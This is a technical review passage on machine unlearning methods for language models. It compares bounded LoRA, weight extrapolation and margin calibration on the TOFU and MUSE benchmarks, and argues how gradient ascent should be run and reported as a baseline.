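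On TOFU's 10% split with Phi-1.5, GradDiff with ordinary LoRA reached a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵ and a utility of 0.28. The tanh version reached a forget quality of 0.34 and a utility of 0.49. The sine version reached 0.94 and 0.52, matching the retrained model's utility. Gradient norms in the feedforward layers stayed between about 10 and 100 instead of climbing to 100,000.

The bound probably does not explain all of this. Weights in a trained language model are typically a few hundredths in size, so a change of up to 1 in every entry would be enough to destroy the model. The sine function also lets a small pair of matrices produce a high-rank update, which may help too. In the same comparison, a method that maximized entropy on the forget set through ordinary LoRA reached 0.79 and 0.52, so changing the loss was almost as effective as bounding the weights.

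Limiting the weights also does not determine where forgetting should stop. On the MUSE news corpus, the sine version scored 5.2 for knowledge of the forget set, far below the retrained model's 33.1, and 42.1 for retained knowledge, compared with the retrained model's 55.0. The method also cannot be used directly for full fine-tuning, because applying φ to the pretrained weights would overwrite them.

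### Memorize, then extrapolate

Huang and colleagues avoid ascent during training. They first train the model to memorize the forget set even better, with a KL penalty that keeps its retain-set predictions close to the original. They then move the weights from the original model in the opposite direction:

```
θ_mem    = result of minimizing  L_forget(θ) + E_retain[ KL(p_θ₀ ‖ p_θ) ]
θ_forget = θ₀ + α (θ₀ − θ_mem)
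```

The training stage has a natural end because the forget loss cannot fall below zero. The developer then sets the amount of forgetting with α, which here is the length of the extrapolation.

The method resembles gradient ascent. If memorization consisted of one plain gradient step on the forget loss, then θ₀ − θ_mem would equal η∇L_forget(θ₀), and the extrapolation would be an ascent step with learning rate αη. Huang and colleagues also found that their forgetting direction was similar to NPO's. Unlike ascent, which recalculates its direction as the model deteriorates, extrapolation follows one straight line.

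Moving along that line should barely change the model's predictions on the retain set if those predictions change almost linearly with its weights. The KL penalty pushes training toward a direction that leaves the retain-set predictions unchanged, and in a linear model the reverse direction would leave them unchanged too. Curvature makes the reverse direction change them, and this error grows roughly with the square of α. The paper proves that its method avoids collapse during training, but the proof does not cover the extrapolated model.

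On the MUSE news corpus, Huang and colleagues tried several values of α with Llama-2-7B:

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
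| α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

Until α reached 8, the model could forget far more than the retrained model while losing almost no retained knowledge. No single value of α matched the retrained model on all four scores. Memorization was closest to the retrained model's at α = 1 or 2, but the privacy score was still strongly negative there, and no value brought it into the target range of −5 to 5. The gain on TOFU was smaller. Llama-2-7B's forget quality was 0.063 at α = 4, only just above the usual threshold, and 0.032 at α = 8.

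Choosing α still requires tests, but computing the model for another value takes only arithmetic on the weights. Huang and colleagues computed models for five values in 4.7 seconds. The method requires three copies of the model, though the extra copies can be stored outside the graphics processor's memory.

### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues argue that the milder methods stop too early, the opposite of ascent's fault. As evidence, they measure the margin between the correct token and its strongest competitor at the position in each forget-set answer where the model is least certain. For Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's 10% split, the retrained model's average margin was −4.01, which makes the correct token about one fifty-fifth as likely as its competitor. NPO's average margin was −2.03, which makes the correct token about one eighth as likely.

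Yin and colleagues tested fourteen methods on three sizes of Llama 3 and found the same pattern, which they call the margin cliff, in 41 of the 42 combinations. The exception was GradDiff on the 8B model, which passed the retrained model's level only after its general ability had collapsed. The fourteen methods included GradDiff, NPO and several NPO variants, but not WGA, H2DF, BLADE, bounded LoRA or extrapolation.

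Their explanation is a balance of forces. Retain-set training indirectly supports some forget-set tokens because the two sets share words and patterns. If the forget loss pushes less on a token as it becomes unlikely, the opposing force can hold the token above the retrained model's level, and further training will not lower it. The theorem assumes that retain-set training provides this floor. One part needs no such assumption. The competitor's probability cannot exceed 1 − p, so

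```
margin = log p − log p(competitor) ≥ log( p / (1 − p) )
```

In 34 of the 42 combinations, the average of the right-hand side was already above the retrained model's margin. This confirms that the gap exists in those models, but it doesn't confirm what causes it.

Other measures can lead to a different conclusion. In experiments by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues on the same 1B model and split, GradDiff gave forget-set answers a probability of 0.047, well below the retrained model's 0.116, so by that measure it had suppressed them too much. Yin and colleagues also measured each model's margin at that model's own least certain position, so the margins do not always compare the same token.

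To test whether the content was still recoverable, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 forget-set examples and questioned it about the rest of the set. On the 1B model, word overlap with the correct answers averaged 0.41 across the fourteen methods, and recovery tended to be greater for methods with a larger margin gap. Some of this may be recovered fluency rather than recovered facts, since the retrained model in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests scored 0.38 on that split without that fine-tuning, by giving plausible answers in the right style.

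Gradient ascent does not stop at the cliff, but it destroyed the model in the run described earlier. Yin and colleagues therefore propose Margin Calibration, a short additional training stage that keeps a strong push only until each token reaches the retrained model's margin:

```
L = L_original method + L_margin + λ L_KL

L_margin = average over tokens of (1/κ) log(1 + exp(κ (m_θ − m_ref)))
push on the margin = σ(κ (m_θ − m_ref))
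```

Here m_θ is the current model's margin on a token and m_ref is the retrained model's. With the paper's setting of κ = 5, the push is 0.99 when m_θ is one unit above m_ref, 0.5 when they are equal and 0.007 when m_θ is one unit below. The KL term compares the current model's predictions on unrelated instructions with the retrained model's. Each run starts from a model already unlearned with another method and trains it with LoRA for 80 steps.

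After the same 20-example fine-tuning, average word overlap fell from 0.41 to 0.18, and all fourteen methods improved. Average model utility also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11 with the same evaluator. The larger models retained general knowledge better. For eleven of the fourteen methods at 3B and 8B, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within three percentage points of its earlier level.

The anchored push also failed to leave models near their anchor. On the 1B model, the average margin ended 30.8 units below the retrained model's. This could be because tokens share weights, so pushing on those above the target can also lower others that have already passed it. The original method's forget loss, which continues to run, could also contribute. Only two of the fourteen models passed the forget-quality test, up from none. Some became detectable in a new way because their confidence on the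 forgotten text was abnormally low.

The main version takes m_ref from a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. Yin and colleagues also tested a version that uses the original model's margins and adds a term to protect the retain set. Average word overlap after fine-tuning was only 0.023 higher than in the main version, but utility dropped further, to 0.07. The margin loss is mostly inactive in this version because the unlearned models start below the original's margins, so the anchored push cannot fully explain the resistance to relearning. Some of the resistance may come from general damage, since a model that answers most questions badly has to relearn more than the forgotten facts from 20 examples.

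## Why newer methods are still compared with gradient ascent

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that long runs of gradient ascent (GA) ruin language models, yet many still use it as a baseline, a simple method that a new one should beat. GA takes little compute and is easy to run. It is also a natural control because many newer losses become GA at one setting. But beating GA means little if the researchers ran it badly, and the way they run it varies considerably across recent papers.

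### Low cost and few settings

A GA step needs a batch from the forget set and one forward and backward pass through the model. Yao counts a backward pass as about twice the work of a forward pass, so a step costs about three forward passes. On the same basis, the other methods compare as follows:

| Method | Cost per step, in forward passes | Extra data or models | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|
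| GA | 3 | None | None |
| NPO | 3 or 4 | The original model, or its losses on the forget set | β |
| GradDiff | 6 | Retain set | Weight of the retain loss |
| H2DF without retain data | 3 | Comparable unseen text | Target range, τ and γ |

The figure for GradDiff assumes that the retain batch is as large as the forget batch. NPO needs a fourth pass if the original model also runs at every step. Huang and colleagues say it needs enough memory for two copies of the model. A developer can avoid the extra pass by computing the original model's losses once and storing them.

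These savings are small compared with the work of tuning. *OpenUnlearning* reports a turnaround of 15 minutes for experiments on its 1-billion-parameter TOFU model, so doubling the compute per step adds much less time than trying 20 combinations of settings. GA still needs a learning rate, a batch size and a stopping point, and Ren and colleagues call it highly sensitive to such choices. Its main practical advantages are that a researcher can add it to any comparison by changing the sign of the loss, and a developer can run it without any retained data.

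### Losses that contain gradient ascent

Ren and colleagues list five groups of methods as variants of GA, including methods that add a retain loss, methods that select which tokens to forget, and NPO. Several of these have a setting that can turn off what the method adds to GA, such as the temperature parameter β in NPO.

For one forget-set answer, let ρ again be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss is (2/β) log(1 + ρ^β). Writing ρ^β as exp(β log ρ) and expanding for small β gives

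```
log(1 + exp(u)) = log 2 + u/2 + u²/8 + …,   with u = β log ρ

L_NPO = (2/β) log 2 + log ρ + (β/4)(log ρ)² + …
```

The term (2/β) log 2 does not depend on the weights, so it has no effect on training. The original model is fixed, so log ρ has the same gradient as log p_θ, which is the GA loss. The terms after log ρ vanish as β approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for both the loss and its gradient. In their synthetic classification task, NPO's training path also approached GA's as they lowered β.

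The expansion also shows that, at an ordinary value of β, the gap between the NPO and GA losses grows with the square of log ρ. It therefore depends on how far the answer's probability has already fallen. At the start of a run ρ is 1, so NPO's first gradient is identical to GA's for any β.

Other losses, such as SimNPO, have similar limits. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens and does not use the original model.

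| Loss | Becomes gradient ascent when |
|---|---|
| NPO | β approaches 0 |
| SimNPO | β approaches 0, apart from a constant factor and the averaging over tokens |
| GradDiff | The weight of the retain loss is 0 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | The exponent α is 0 |
| H2DF | Both ends of the target range rise without limit, apart from a small penalty on the adapter weights |

If a loss becomes gradient ascent (GA) at one value of an extra setting, and researchers tune that setting on the same measure they report, the loss should at least tie with GA, because they could always choose that value. Beating GA then shows that the new part of the loss helps, but not that the resulting model is close to a retrained one.

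### Beating a ruined model

Beating GA is even less of an achievement when the GA model has collapsed. In the MUSE news results that Huang and colleagues report, the GA model scores 0.0 on verbatim memorization, knowledge of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set. Any method that leaves a working model will beat it on retained knowledge, where the original model scores 55.2.

Yet GA scores 17.0 on privacy in the same results, closer to the ideal of zero than the paper's proposed extrapolation method, whose best version scores −18.4. Judging by privacy alone would therefore favor GA over the proposed method, even though GA ruined the model.

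*OpenUnlearning* shows how much the choice of measures can change the ranking of a method based on ascent. It compares eight methods on TOFU's 10% split and combines their scores with a harmonic mean. GradDiff comes last when the total includes privacy and first when it does not:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Total with privacy | Total without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
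| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When privacy is left out, the total score is the harmonic mean of the forgetting and utility scores. On this total, GradDiff scores nearly twice as high as the retrained model it is supposed to imitate, because the forgetting score does not penalize removing too much.

The tuning had the same problem, because the researchers chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone. They left out the privacy scores, which require a retrained model and comparable unseen data. This favours settings that forget too much, so GradDiff's last place may be partly due to how its settings were chosen. A milder setting might have scored better on privacy, but the researchers would have rejected it if its combined score for forgetting and utility was lower.

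### How recent papers run the baseline

One benchmark study from 2025 and three method papers from 2026 follow different practices, so "gradient ascent" in a results table can mean different things. These four works were not selected systematically, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

| Work | Plain GA in the main comparison | Learning rate | Model scored | Retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
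| *OpenUnlearning* | No, only GradDiff | Five values tried for GradDiff | Best setting by forgetting and utility | Used by GradDiff |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | 10⁻⁵ for every method | Last epoch | GA tested with and without it |
| Yao, TOFU | Yes | 10⁻⁴ for every method | After 500 updates | None for GA, some for H2DF |
| Yao, MUSE news | Yes | 2 × 10⁻⁵ for every method | Checkpoint chosen on validation data | None for GA or the main H2DF run |
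| Yin and colleagues | No, only a demonstration | One fixed value | Course of the run | None for GA |

None of the three method papers reports a search for GA's best learning rate. Using the same rate for every method can favour one whose push to forget fades during training over one whose push does not. *OpenUnlearning* tuned GradDiff over five learning rates and four weights for the retain loss. However, the lowest learning rate it tried was 10⁻⁵, the rate at which plain GA collapsed on TOFU's 5% split in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

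The choice of checkpoint matters just as much. Scoring the last epoch shows how GA performs without early stopping, which penalizes it heavily if the run is long, while scoring the best epoch shows how well it can do.

Published results for GA can differ even when the settings are the same. Huang and colleagues ran TOFU with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as Zhang and colleagues, and with a Llama-2 model of the same size. In Huang and colleagues' main results, GA has a forget quality of 0.014 and a utility of 0.633, almost the same as the original model's 0.635. NPO does slightly worse on both, with a forget quality of 0.007 and a utility of 0.632. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that GA's utility fell to zero on the 5% split.

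The size of the forget set is a likely explanation, although the results table does not list the split. On the 1% split, ten epochs is only 10 to 20 updates, which may be too few for GA to make the model collapse. GA can therefore look harmless or disastrous at the same learning rate, depending on the size of the forget set.

Comparisons are also unfair when only one method gets retain data. On TOFU, Yao gave H2DF some retain data and GA none, so any difference between them combines the effects of the target range and the extra data. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by running both GA and NPO with and without a retain loss.

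### A clear win and a near-tie

Zhang and colleagues plot each method at its peak forget quality, which helps GA by leaving out its later collapse. GA still falls behind NPO on all three TOFU splits. They did not tune GA's learning rate on TOFU, and they may have missed a brief peak on the larger splits. Even so, their comparison is better evidence against GA than a comparison of final models would be, because late collapse alone cannot explain the result.

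In Yao's TOFU runs with seed 42, GA and NPO are almost impossible to tell apart:

| Measure | Before unlearning | GA | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget NLL | 1.004 | 1.560 | 1.561 |
| Retain NLL | 0.997 | 1.280 | 1.282 |
| Forget F1 | 0.441 | 0.312 | 0.310 |
| Retain F1 | 0.446 | 0.334 | 0.333 |

Although the run made 500 updates, the forget loss rose by only 0.56 per token, and NPO behaves differently from GA only as answers become much less likely than they were before unlearning. The two runs also shared a seed, so they probably started from the same gradient and saw the same batches in the same order.

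How much NPO's weight W had fallen by the end depends on a detail of the implementation. Yin and colleagues point out that the published NPO loss adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer. Some code might average it instead, which would make W fall much more slowly. The paper on H2DF gives neither the value of β nor this detail. For a 30-token answer with β = 0.1, the average rise in loss would give

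| Change in log-probability | log ρ | W at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Summed over 30 tokens | −16.7 | 0.32 |
| Averaged over tokens | −0.56 | 0.97 |

If the code averaged, NPO was practically GA throughout the run. If it summed, NPO's push had fallen to about a third of GA's, and gradient clipping might explain the near-tie instead. Yao's training setup shortened any gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1. When the gradients of both methods exceed that limit, clipping removes any reduction that applies equally to the whole batch. AdamW also cancels part of such a reduction. The methods would then differ only because W differs between answers, and those differences may have been small. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report gradient lengths.

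Yao reports NPO on TOFU only for seed 42, and one seed is also weak evidence about whether the methods are equivalent. GA's results varied widely between seeds, and GA went further with seed 44, where NPO's results might have begun to differ from GA's.

NPO and GA can also tie when both models have collapsed. In the MUSE results of Huang and colleagues, NPO without a retain loss scores 0.0 for memorization, forgotten knowledge and retained knowledge, as GA does. NPO diverges more slowly than GA, but a test may not show this if both models have barely changed or both have collapsed.

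### Should researchers drop it?

Yin and colleagues leave plain GA out of their comparison of fourteen methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". This is reasonable for their question, because they measure where unlearning methods settle relative to a retrained model. GA does not settle, so any figure for it would mostly reflect when someone stopped the run.

Their demonstration is weaker evidence against GA as a baseline. It starts from a model already treated with another method, then updates on one example at a time at a fixed learning rate. The loss on the retain set reached the hundreds within about ten steps. This shows that GA can diverge severely, but not how well a gentler run from the original model would do.

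Collapse alone also does not justify excluding GA, because the comparison keeps GradDiff. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with GradDiff had word overlaps of 0.09 or less with the correct answers about real authors and world facts, and Yin and colleagues describe that result as degenerate in the same sense as GA's.

A more general argument for dropping GA is that comparison with a weak baseline makes a new method look better than it is. In *OpenUnlearning*'s ranking that includes privacy, SimNPO scored 0.53 and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten, scored 0.52. A paper that claims progress should compare its method with these two, whether or not it includes GA.

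GA is still worth keeping as a control. When a new loss contains GA, running GA alone repeats the experiment without the new part, and without that comparison it is hard to tell what the new part contributes. For example, the near-tie between GA and NPO in Yao's results suggests that the run did not test what distinguishes NPO. A long GA run can also be used to check the evaluation, because a test that gives a ruined model a high score does not measure successful unlearning. When a developer has no retain set, GA is a more relevant reference than GradDiff.

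### What a fair comparison would report

GA should get as many tuning runs as the new method, and the range of learning rates should extend low enough that the best one is not the lowest tried. Researchers should choose the settings and the checkpoint using only data that a developer would have, and explain how they chose them. If they also use a retrained model to find the best checkpoint, they should do so for every method and label the result as a best case.

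Plotting retain loss against forget loss every few updates, for several seeds, would be more informative than reporting a single point. Researchers could then compare methods at equal amounts of forgetting and see whether they differ at all. In Yao's seed-42 runs, GA and H2DF happened to end at nearly the same forget loss, 1.560 and 1.565, and H2DF had the lower retain loss, 1.217 against 1.280. But GradDiff reached a retain loss of 1.220 at a forget loss of 1.538, so the retain data may explain much of H2DF's advantage.

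To settle that, researchers would need to run each forget loss both with and without the same retain data. They should also report results for the original and retrained models, a measure of fluency, and scores that penalize forgetting too much as well as too little. Reported compute should include the tuning runs and any retrained model needed to choose among them. Otherwise, a method that takes 20 attempts appears to use as little compute as one that works the first time.
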